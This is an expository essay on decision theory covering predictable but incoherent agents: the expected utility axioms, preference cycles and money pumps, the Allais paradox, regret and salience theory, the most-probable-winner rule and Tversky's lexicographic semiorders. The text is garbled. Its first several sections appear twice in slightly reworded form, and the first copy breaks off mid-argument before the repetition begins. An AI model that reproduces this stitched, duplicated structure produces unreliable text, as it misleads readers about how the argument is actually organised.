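# Reasoning about agents whose behaviour is predictable but whose preferences are not coherent

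## What it means to be predictable without being coherent

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent can be a person, a firm, a committee, an animal or a computer program. In the standard model, expected utility theory, each possible outcome has a number called its utility. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility, with outcomes weighted by their probability.

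Many agents do not fit the model. Some are erratic, but others break its rules so consistently that anyone who watches them for a while can forecast their next choice. These predictable agents are more puzzling for an outsider who wants to trade with them, play against them or make decisions for them. The outsider may be able to forecast their choices very well, but there is no single scale of value behind those choices to reason with.

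### Preferences, menus and policies

A preference is a comparison between two options. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ~ B that it is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B that it finds A at least as good as B. The usual convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows, takes ≿ as basic and defines the other two from it. A ≻ B then means that A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not, and A ~ B means that both hold.

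A menu is the set of options available in one choice, and a policy is the full rule for what the agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. An observer sees parts of the policy and wants to infer the agent's preferences from them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, so that preferences could be read directly from choices. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

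According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists prefer to think of a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. But a person can choose without having such a judgement. She may not know, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. If she is forced to pick, she will pick one, and an observer who equates preference with choice will record a preference she does not have. Still, an outsider often has little besides choices to go on, so revealed preference is a natural place to start, as long as the outsider remembers that it is an assumption.

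### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a set of conditions under which an agent's preferences fit the expected utility model. The conditions concern lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. Let pA + (1 − p)C stand for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The modern version has four axioms:

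- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: comparisons link up into a ranking. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. For any C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

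Many people find continuity too strong because they would not accept any chance of death, however small, in return for ten dollars. A good reply, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, is that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has caused more trouble. It was not a separate condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's appendix, as Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox*, but emerged as one in the following years.

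The theorem is an "if and only if". An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. The function is unique once someone has fixed its zero point and its unit. The agent need not calculate anything, or know that u exists. It only has to choose as if it were maximising the sum.

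Suppose a traveller maximises expected utility. She likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. From her ranking and that one indifference, an observer can forecast her choice between any two lotteries over the three cities, including lotteries she has never been offered.

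Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms over a stated set of outcomes, so whether an agent counts as coherent can depend on which outcomes are chosen. In the extreme case, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other. If whole histories count as outcomes, no behaviour can show that an agent is incoherent, so an observer has to settle what the outcomes are before the charge of incoherence means anything.

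### Two properties, four combinations

A policy is predictable if an observer can forecast its actions or their probabilities. For example, an agent that chooses tea 70% of the time and coffee otherwise is predictable in this sense. Predictability depends partly on who is observing and what they have seen so far, whereas coherence concerns how the agent's preferences fit with one another. The two are easy to confuse because a utility function can be used both to show that preferences are consistent and to forecast behaviour.

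A shopper who always buys the cheapest bag of rice is both predictable and coherent. A collector with a complete and consistent ranking of ten thousand paintings is coherent, but if her taste follows no feature that a dealer can make out, he may be unable to predict her choice between two paintings that are new to him, even after watching her make fifty choices. An agent that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A is predictable but not coherent. Three observations are enough to forecast all its choices between two of these options, but no utility function fits them. An agent that has the same cycle of preferences but reverses its direction from time to time, at no steady rate and for reasons that leave no trace, is neither predictable nor coherent.

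### An agent that goes round in a circle

An agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has a preference cycle, which violates transitivity. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself.

Such an agent can be an ordinary person. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 who compares three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because the more prestigious post costs him only $500 in each case. But he prefers C to A because the difference is $1,000. Each preference sounds sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle that may expose him to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to him, that leaves him paying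 for what he could have kept for free. A pump needs more than a cycle to work.

The cycle also limits what an observer can forecast. A coherent agent takes whichever available option it ranks highest, so its choices between pairs determine its choices from larger menus. The cyclic agent's choices between pairs don't determine what it will take from the menu {A, B, C}, because whichever option it takes, it prefers another on the menu. One rule that Gustafsson considers permits an option only if the agent prefers no other available option to it, so that rule permits nothing on this menu. A more lenient rule permits all three, because it excludes an option only when the agent prefers some rival both to that option and to everything that option beats.

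Neither rule yields a forecast, but the agent will still do something when offered all three contracts. It may always take B, or choose at random. Hansson, in *Preference-based choice functions*, treats choice and preference as distinct categories and looks for a method of deriving choices from preferences that gives reasonable results even when the preferences are cyclic. Such a method is only a proposal, so to know what this particular agent does with three options, an observer has to watch it choose from three options or have good grounds for assuming a rule.

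### The Allais choices

Cycles break transitivity. The most famous violation of expected utility leaves transitivity alone and is far more common than one might expect. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1952 and published it the following year. It consists of two choices, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | Option P | Option Q |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 0.10; 100 with probability 0.89; 0 with probability 0.01 |
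| Second choice | 100 with probability 0.11; 0 with probability 0.89 | 500 with probability 0.10; 0 with probability 0.90 |

Many people take P in the first choice and Q in the second. Suppose that some utility function u fits them. The first choice then gives

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

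The second choice gives

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever the values of u. Saying that the person is very cautious, or that the extra 400 million means little to her, does not remove the contradiction, because the values of u would already reflect caution of that kind.

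The usual explanation is that the person violates independence. Let L be a lottery that gives 500 with probability 10/11 and 0 with probability 1/11. In both choices, P then gives a 0.11 chance of 100, and Q gives a 0.11 chance of L. In the remaining 0.89 of cases, the person gets the same amount whichever option she takes, which is 100 in the first choice and 0 in the second. Under independence, this common part should make no difference, so she should take P both times if she prefers 100 to L, and Q both times if she prefers L. The argument also assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin stresses that the experiments alone cannot show whether people violate independence, this assumption, or both.

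Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and eventually reported that 46% of the answers violated expected utility, though he did not select his sample rigorously. Five more careful studies between 1968 and 1979 found violations in 27% to 61% of subjects, in small groups of 19 to 72 people. The 61% comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had skilfully tuned their prizes and probabilities; Mongin puts the other results mostly between 27% and 42%. So an observer who knows nothing about a particular person should not be confident that she will violate the theory. But most people who do violate it choose P and then Q, rather than Q and then P. A forecaster can use this regularity, but would miss it by insisting on a utility function.

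An observer can still measure the beliefs of people who don't maximise expected utility. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to infer someone's degrees of belief from her bets, assuming that she maximises expected utility. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) extends his method to a wider class of agents, whose attitude to risk can produce the Allais pattern. One such agent, Bob, values each extra cent equally and believes that a coin is fair, but will pay no more than 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. An observer using Ramsey's original method would conclude that Bob thinks heads has a 10% chance. Bob's betting is regular, and the observer's mistake is to assume that he maximises expected utility.

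### Preference, error or description

When someone takes P and then Q, an observer has three explanations to weigh.

Her choices may be deliberate. Allais thought very prudent people choose this way, and Mongin argues that he intended the example as an objection to the theory's account of rationality rather than a finding about human weakness. On this view, a fall in the chance of winning from 1 to 0.99 matters more to her than a fall from 0.11 to 0.10, and she is not making a mistake.

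Or she may have made a mistake, perhaps because she was tired or read 0.10 and 0.11 as the same number. But if people made mistakes equally often on both choices, the two violating patterns would be equally common, and they are not. This counts against the simplest account of error, but it does not rule out that people make mistakes more often on one choice than on the other.

The remaining possibility is that the observer has misdescribed the outcomes. The table treats 0 as the same result wherever it occurs. But a person who wins nothing after turning down a guaranteed 100 million has something to regret, whereas in the second choice she would probably have won nothing anyway. Suppose that u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.15, and that winning nothing with regret has a utility of −1. In the first choice P is worth 1 and Q 0.995, and in the second P is worth 0.11 and Q 0.115. She therefore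 maximises expected utility by taking P in the first choice and Q in the second.

I find this repair attractive in the Allais case, but it is suspiciously cheap.

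## What it means to be predictable without being coherent

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent can be a person, a firm, a committee, an animal or a computer program. The standard model, expected utility theory, gives each possible outcome a number called its utility. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

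Many agents do not fit the model of coherent preferences. Some are erratic. Others break the model's rules so consistently that anyone who watches them for a while can predict their next choice. These agents are more puzzling to an outsider who wants to trade with them, play against them or decide something on their behalf. The outsider may predict their choices very well, but the agents have no single scale of value for the outsider to reason with.

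### Preferences, menus and policies

A preference compares two options. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B means that it finds A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows the usual convention of defining the first two relations in terms of ≿. A ≻ B holds when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not, and A ~ B holds when both A ≿ B and B ≿ A hold.

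A menu is the set of options available in one choice, and a policy is the full rule for what the agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. An observer sees parts of the policy and wants to infer the agent's preferences from them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, so that preferences would follow directly from choices. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

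According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, rather than as the choice itself. The difference matters when the agent has no such judgement. Someone asked whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty may not know. If she is forced to pick, an observer who equates preference with choice will record a preference that she does not have. Still, an observer often has little besides choices to go on, so revealed preference is a natural place to start, as long as the observer remembers that it is an assumption.

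### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a set of conditions under which an agent's preferences fit the expected utility model. The conditions concern lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. Let pA + (1 − p)C stand for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The modern version has four axioms:

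- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: comparisons link up into a ranking. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. For any C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

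Continuity strikes many people as too strong, since they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory answers this well by pointing out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has caused more trouble. Mongin (2019) notes in *The Allais paradox* that it was not a separate condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's appendix. It emerged as one in the years that followed.

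The theorem is an "if and only if". An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. The function is unique once someone has fixed its zero point and its unit. The agent need not calculate anything, or know that u exists. It only has to choose as if it were maximising the sum.

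When an agent's preferences are coherent, an observer can predict many of its choices from a few known preferences. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The observer can now predict the traveller's choice between any two lotteries over the three cities, including ones she has never been offered.

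Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms over a stated set of outcomes, so calling an agent incoherent is meaningful only once the observer has settled what the outcomes are. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which whole histories count as outcomes. Any history of behaviour is then consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other.

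### Two properties, four combinations

A policy is predictable if an observer can forecast it, even if only as probabilities. For example, an agent that takes tea seven times in ten and coffee otherwise is predictable. Predictability depends partly on who is observing and what they have seen so far, whereas coherence concerns how an agent's preferences fit with one another. The two are easy to confuse because a utility function can be used both to show that an agent's preferences are consistent and to forecast its behaviour.

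An agent that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A is predictable but not coherent. Three observations are enough to forecast all its choices between two of these options, but no utility function fits them. If the agent reversed this cycle from time to time, at no steady rate and for reasons that leave no trace, it would be neither predictable nor coherent. A collector with a complete and consistent ranking of ten thousand paintings is coherent. But if her taste follows no feature that a dealer can make out, he may watch her make fifty choices and still have no idea which of two paintings that are new to him she will choose. A shopper who always buys the cheapest bag of rice is both predictable and coherent.

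### An agent that goes round in a circle

An agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a preference cycle, which violates the transitivity axiom. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself.

Such an agent can be an ordinary person. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic in 1955 is choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He takes the more prestigious post when it pays only $500 less, so he prefers A to B and B to C. But A pays $1,000 less than C, and for that difference he prefers C. Each preference sounds sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle. This may expose him to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to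 him, that leaves him paying for what he could have kept for free, though a pump needs more than a cycle to work.

The cycle also limits what an observer can predict. A coherent agent's choices between pairs determine its choices from larger menus, because it takes whatever it ranks highest. Here the pairwise choices don't determine what the agent will choose from {A, B, C}, because for each option it prefers another on the menu. One rule that Gustafsson considers permits an option only if the agent prefers no other available option to it, so the rule permits nothing on this menu. A more lenient rule excludes an option only if the agent prefers some rival both to that option and to everything the agent likes less than that option. This rule permits all three.

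Neither rule yields a forecast, but the agent will still do something when offered all three contracts. It may always take B, or choose at random. Hansson's *Preference-based choice functions* treats choice and preference as distinct categories and looks for a method of deriving choices that gives reasonable results even when preferences are cyclic. But the agent may not follow such a method, so an observer who wants to know what it does with three options has to watch it choose from three, or have good grounds for assuming it follows a particular rule.

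### The Allais choices

Cycles break transitivity. The most famous violation of expected utility theory leaves transitivity alone. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1952 and published it the following year. It consists of two choices, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | Option P | Option Q |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 0.10; 100 with probability 0.89; 0 with probability 0.01 |
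| Second choice | 100 with probability 0.11; 0 with probability 0.89 | 500 with probability 0.10; 0 with probability 0.90 |

Many people take P in the first choice and Q in the second. Suppose that some utility function u fits them. The first choice then gives

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

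The second choice gives

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever the values of u. Saying that the person is very cautious, or that the extra 400 million means little to her, does not resolve the contradiction, because the values of u would already reflect that.

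The axiom usually thought to fail here is independence. Let L be a lottery that gives 500 with probability 10/11 and 0 with probability 1/11. In both choices, P gives a 0.11 chance of 100, and Q gives a 0.11 chance of playing L. With the remaining probability of 0.89, both options give the same prize, which is 100 in the first choice and 0 in the second. Independence implies that this shared prize should make no difference, so anyone who prefers 100 to L should take P both times, and anyone who prefers L should take Q both times. The argument also assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. As Mongin stresses, the experiments alone cannot show whether people violate independence, this assumption, or both.

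Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and eventually reported that 46% of responses violated expected utility, though he did not select his sample rigorously. Five more careful studies between 1968 and 1979, with groups of 19 to 72 people, found rates from 27% to 61%. The 61% comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had skilfully tuned their prizes and probabilities. Mongin puts the other results between 27% and 42%. So an observer who knows nothing about a particular person should not be very confident that she will violate the theory. But most people who violate it choose P and then Q, and few choose Q and then P. A forecaster can use that regularity, but would miss it by insisting that people's choices fit a utility function.

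We can still measure what these people believe, even though they don't maximise expected utility. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to infer someone's degrees of belief from her bets, assuming that she maximises expected utility. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, extends the method to a wider class of agents, whose attitude to risk can produce the Allais pattern. One of them is Bob, who values each extra cent equally and believes that a coin is fair, but will pay no more than 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Bob's betting is regular, but an observer using Ramsey's original method would wrongly conclude that he gives heads a 10% chance, because the method assumes that he maximises expected utility.

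### Preference, error or description

When someone takes P and then Q, an observer has three explanations to weigh.

She may stand by her choices. Allais thought that very prudent people choose this way, and Mongin argues that he intended the example as an objection to the theory's account of rationality rather than as a finding about human weakness. On this view, she makes no mistake in caring more about a fall in the chance of winning from 1 to 0.99 than about a fall from 0.11 to 0.10.

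Or she may have made a mistake, perhaps because she was tired or read 0.10 and 0.11 as the same number. But if people made mistakes equally often on both choices, the two violating patterns would be equally common, and they are not. This counts against the simplest account of error, but it does not rule out that people make mistakes more often on one choice than on the other.

The remaining possibility is that the observer has misdescribed the outcomes. The table lists 0 as the same result in both choices, but a person who wins nothing after turning down a certain 100 million has something to regret, while a person who wins nothing in the second choice would probably have won nothing anyway. Suppose that u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.15, and that winning nothing and regretting it has a utility of −1. In the first choice, P is worth 1 and Q is worth 0.995. In the second, P is worth 0.11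 and Q is worth 0.115. So she maximises expected utility both times by taking P and then Q.

The repair is plausible here, but it is suspiciously easy, because an observer could rescue the axioms from any violation in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory raises this worry. Even the agent with the A-B-C cycle becomes coherent if "C when the alternative was A" and "C when the alternative was B" count as different outcomes. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. That is the right standard, but an outsider cannot simply apply it, because what the agent cares about is in dispute.

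Further choices can help explain the pattern. Someone who meant her choices will probably repeat them, even after a friend explains the algebra. If they were a mistake, she should make it less often with practice. If regret causes the pattern, the pattern should appear only when there is an opportunity for regret, even in choices that have nothing to do with Allais's numbers.

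## Decision rules that break the axioms in a regular way

An agent with circular preferences may be following a simple rule. An observer who knows the rule can predict choices that nobody has yet observed. Whether the agent is being sensible is a separate question, and the answer varies a good deal from rule to rule.

### Numbers for pairs of options

An agent with a utility function prefers x to y when u(x) − u(y) is positive. *The Nontransitive Consumer* (Shafer, 1974) replaces this difference with a single function of both options, v(x, y), which is positive when the agent prefers x to y and zero when it is indifferent. Swapping the options reverses the sign, so v(x, y) = −v(y, x). Economists often interpret the size of v as strength of preference, with values near zero for hard choices.

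Utility differences cannot produce a cycle, because they cancel out on the way round:

[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0.

The values v(A, B), v(B, C) and v(C, A) can all be positive, because they don't have to add up to zero. When they are all positive, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Shafer showed that a consistent theory of demand is still possible for such a consumer, and that economists can work out what the consumer buys by solving a constrained maximisation problem.

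On its own, v does little more than record preferences. Any agent that can compare every pair in a finite set of options has such a function, since we can assign 1 to each strict preference, −1 to its reverse and 0 to indifference. With ten options, an observer would have to watch the agent choose from all 45 pairs to learn v this way. To predict a choice she hasn't seen, she needs a rule that generates the values of v.

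### Extending the comparison to lotteries

One such rule is skew-symmetric bilinear utility, which Kreweras described in 1961 and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later derived from axioms. It starts from v for pairs of outcomes and extends it to lotteries. If lottery L gives outcome x with probability L(x), and lottery M gives outcome y with probability M(y), then

V(L, M) = Σₓ Σᵧ L(x) M(y) v(x, y),

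and the agent prefers L to M when V(L, M) is positive. In other words, we pair each possible result of L with each possible result of M, and average v over the pairs as if the two lotteries were independent. "Skew-symmetric" means that swapping the lotteries reverses the sign, and "bilinear" means that V is a plain weighted average in the probabilities of each lottery. When v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the formula reduces to a difference in expected utility.

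Take the academic who prefers a full professorship (A) to an associate one (B), B to an assistant one (C), and C to A. Suppose that v(A, B) = 1, v(B, C) = 1 and v(C, A) = 2. He now has to choose between C for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. For the lottery against C,

V = p × (−2) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 3p,

so he takes the lottery when p is below 1/3 and C when p is above it. This is odd, because he prefers A to B and yet a better chance of A puts him off the lottery. But it follows directly from his cycle, since he likes B more than C and C more than A.

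An observer can also infer v from his choices. If he is indifferent at p = 1/3, then v(C, A) is twice v(B, C). A similar question about lotteries over B and C gives her the remaining ratio. The unit is arbitrary, so these two points of indifference are enough for her to predict his choice between any two lotteries over the three contracts.

The theory still rules out some preferences. If an agent prefers both L and L′ to M, it must prefer every mixture of L and L′ to M, because V for the mixture is a weighted average of two positive numbers. The theory would be wrong about an agent that preferred both L and L′ to M but preferred M to a coin toss between them.

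Fishburn thought that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and he acknowledged that most decision theorists disagreed. The formula can't settle this dispute because it doesn't explain why v has the values it has. To explain those values, we need rules that include some psychology.

### Three gambles on one die

Suppose that a single roll of a die picks one of three equally likely states, and that three gambles pay as follows:

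| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each gamble pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so anyone who cares only about the chance of each payoff is indifferent between the three gambles.

People may also care about what they would have won had they chosen differently. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed regret theory from this idea, and David Bell proposed something similar the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. The agent compares two gambles state by state and gives large payoff differences more than proportional weight. In a simple version, v is the mean of d|d|, where d is the payoff difference in each state, so each difference is squared but keeps its sign.

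For A against B, the differences are −1, −1 and 2. The values of d|d| are −1, −1 and 4, and their mean is 2/3, so the agent prefers A. The one large regret it risks by choosing B outweighs the two small regrets it risks by choosing A. B against C and C against A have the same three differences in another order, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

An agent that picks whichever option is more likely to pay more has the same cycle in the opposite direction. B pays more than A in two of the three states, C pays more than B in two, and A pays more than C in two, so the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

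The two rules belong to one family, in which the agent raises the size of each difference to a power k and keeps the sign. A's advantage over B is then (2ᵏ − 2)/3. Setting k = 2 gives the regret rule. At k = 1 the advantage is zero and the agent compares average payoffs. When k is below 1 the cycle reverses, and as k approaches 0 we get the most-probable-winner rule, which ignores the size of the differences. So an observer who knows that an agent uses a rule from this family can tell from the direction of its cycle whether it gives large differences more or less than their proportional weight.

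She can also forecast how much the agent will pay. The regretful agent will pay up to about 0.24 to exchange B for A, because above that the mean of d|d| is negative. The agent that wants the probable winner will pay any amount below 1, which is half of the gamble's average payoff, to exchange A for B, because B minus the fee still pays more in two states out of three.

Both forecasts depend on the gambles sharing a die. If each gamble had its own die, every comparison would be balanced, so both agents would be indifferent. Someone who still goes round the same cycle when the dice are separate therefore follows neither rule.

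### Is regret a good reason?

A regretful agent's preferences can be quite orderly apart from their cycles. The statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from axioms about acts, which are options whose results depend on which state occurs. Fishburn's *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) obtains a regret-type rule by weakening Savage's ordering axiom and making one of his other principles an explicit axiom. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, dropped transitivity and strengthened some of the remaining axioms. When more than two acts were available, he let the preference between any two depend on the others. Fishburn notes that such an agent's preferences still determine a unique probability for each state, so the agent has definite beliefs.

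Regret theory still rules out some cycles. If one gamble pays more than another in every state, an agent that prefers the worse one to some third gamble must also prefer the better one to it. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, note that this weak condition seems to be the only systematic limit on the cycles the theory allows. A person who violated it would refute every version of the theory. The version with d|d| is much easier to refute, since a single price far from 0.24 would be enough.

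Bell defends regret along the same lines as the repair of the Allais choices, arguing that money alone may not describe the result and that a person may be willing to give up some money to avoid regret. This seems reasonable to me, since we don't call people irrational for paying to avoid other unpleasant feelings, though the defence is weaker if the person never finds out what the other gamble paid.

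Salience theory offers another explanation for the same choices, which is that people pay more attention to states in which the payoffs contrast sharply. The agent multiplies each difference in utility by a weight for how much the state stands out. The function d|d| has this form, with d as the difference and |d| as the weight. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report a proof that a smooth version of salience theory is a special case of generalised regret theory. An observer can therefore forecast a person's choices from v without knowing whether she fears regret or overlooks the less striking states.

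One way to test whether the cycle comes from fear of regret or from attention to a striking contrast is to promise her, before she chooses, that nobody will ever reveal what the rejected gamble would have paid. If she fears regret, the cycle should weaken or vanish. If the contrast catches her attention, the cycle should persist, because she still sees both sets of payoffs when she chooses. The answer matters to anyone acting for her, since she may want an adviser to protect her from regret but is unlikely to want one to copy her lapses of attention.

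### Backing the probable winner

The most-probable-winner rule can produce a cycle even when the gambles are independent. Steinhaus and Trybula described this paradox in 1959, and one of their examples concerned the strength of randomly selected steel bars. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrate it with three investment portfolios:

- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
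- B pays $3 million for certain.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

Portfolio A pays more than B with probability 2/3, and B pays more than C with probability 2/3. C pays more than A with probability 5/9, because C pays $5 million with probability 1/3, which is always more than A pays, and C pays $2 million while A pays $1 million with probability 2/9. An investor who always chooses whichever of two portfolios is more likely to pay more therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although all three pay $3 million on average.

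To see how strong such a cycle can be, we can replace the 2/3 in A and C with a probability p, and the 1/3 with 1 − p. A then beats B with probability p, B beats C with probability p, and C beats A with probability (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p². Raising p increases the first two probabilities and decreases the third, so the smallest of the three is largest when p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Steinhaus and Trybula proved that this is the maximum for any three independent gambles.

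The winning probabilities can be slightly higher when the gambles share their states. In any one state, A cannot beat B while B beats C and C beats A, so the probabilities of these three events add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most 2/3. The gambles on one die reach this limit. The limit rises with more gambles, and Fishburn gives an example with four gambles and four equally likely states, in which each gamble pays more than the next in three of the states.

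For independent gambles, the most-probable-winner rule is a case of skew-symmetric bilinear utility. If v(x, y) is 1 when x is the larger payoff, −1 when it is the smaller and 0 for a tie, then V is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The regret rule gives no cycle here, although the two rules produced opposite cycles on the die. Using d|d|, with d in millions of dollars, the regretful agent prefers C to B, B to A and C to A.

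The rule predicts that changing a payoff will have no effect as long as it doesn't change which option pays more. If C paid $500 million instead of $5 million, the investor's choices should stay the same, because $5 million was already the highest payoff. A switch to C over B would refute the rule.

This also makes the rule hard to defend for someone who keeps the payoff. She would give up a certain $10 for a 51% chance of $11 and a 49% chance of nothing. But Butler and Pogrebna describe a fund manager who rewards whichever broker picks the better-performing portfolio. A broker who wants the bonus should pick the probable winner, even when those choices form a cycle. Since the broker cares about the bonus rather than the portfolio's return, this example defends the rule only for contests, not for investment in general.

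People can apply a similar rule to the features of a single option. Fishburn recounts a 1954 study in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare hypothetical marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A student who only counts advantages prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time by two features to one.

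### Small differences that add up

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a rule that ignores a difference until it is large enough. He used five gambles, each of which pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
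| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose an agent cares most about the probability of winning but ignores differences of up to 2/24. If two gambles are that close, it picks the one with the larger prize. Otherwise it picks the one more likely to win. It therefore prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, each time for an extra 25 cents. But the probabilities of winning a and e differ by 4/24, so it prefers e to a. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that one feature takes priority, as the first letter does in a dictionary, and "semiorder" refers to the threshold below which differences don't count.

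An observer who knows the threshold can forecast all ten choices between the five gambles, and choices involving new ones. For example, the agent will prefer a 12/24 chance of $3.75 to a, b and c, but will prefer d and e to it. The academic with the three contracts may be following the same rule, with salary taking priority and a threshold somewhere between $500 and $1,000.

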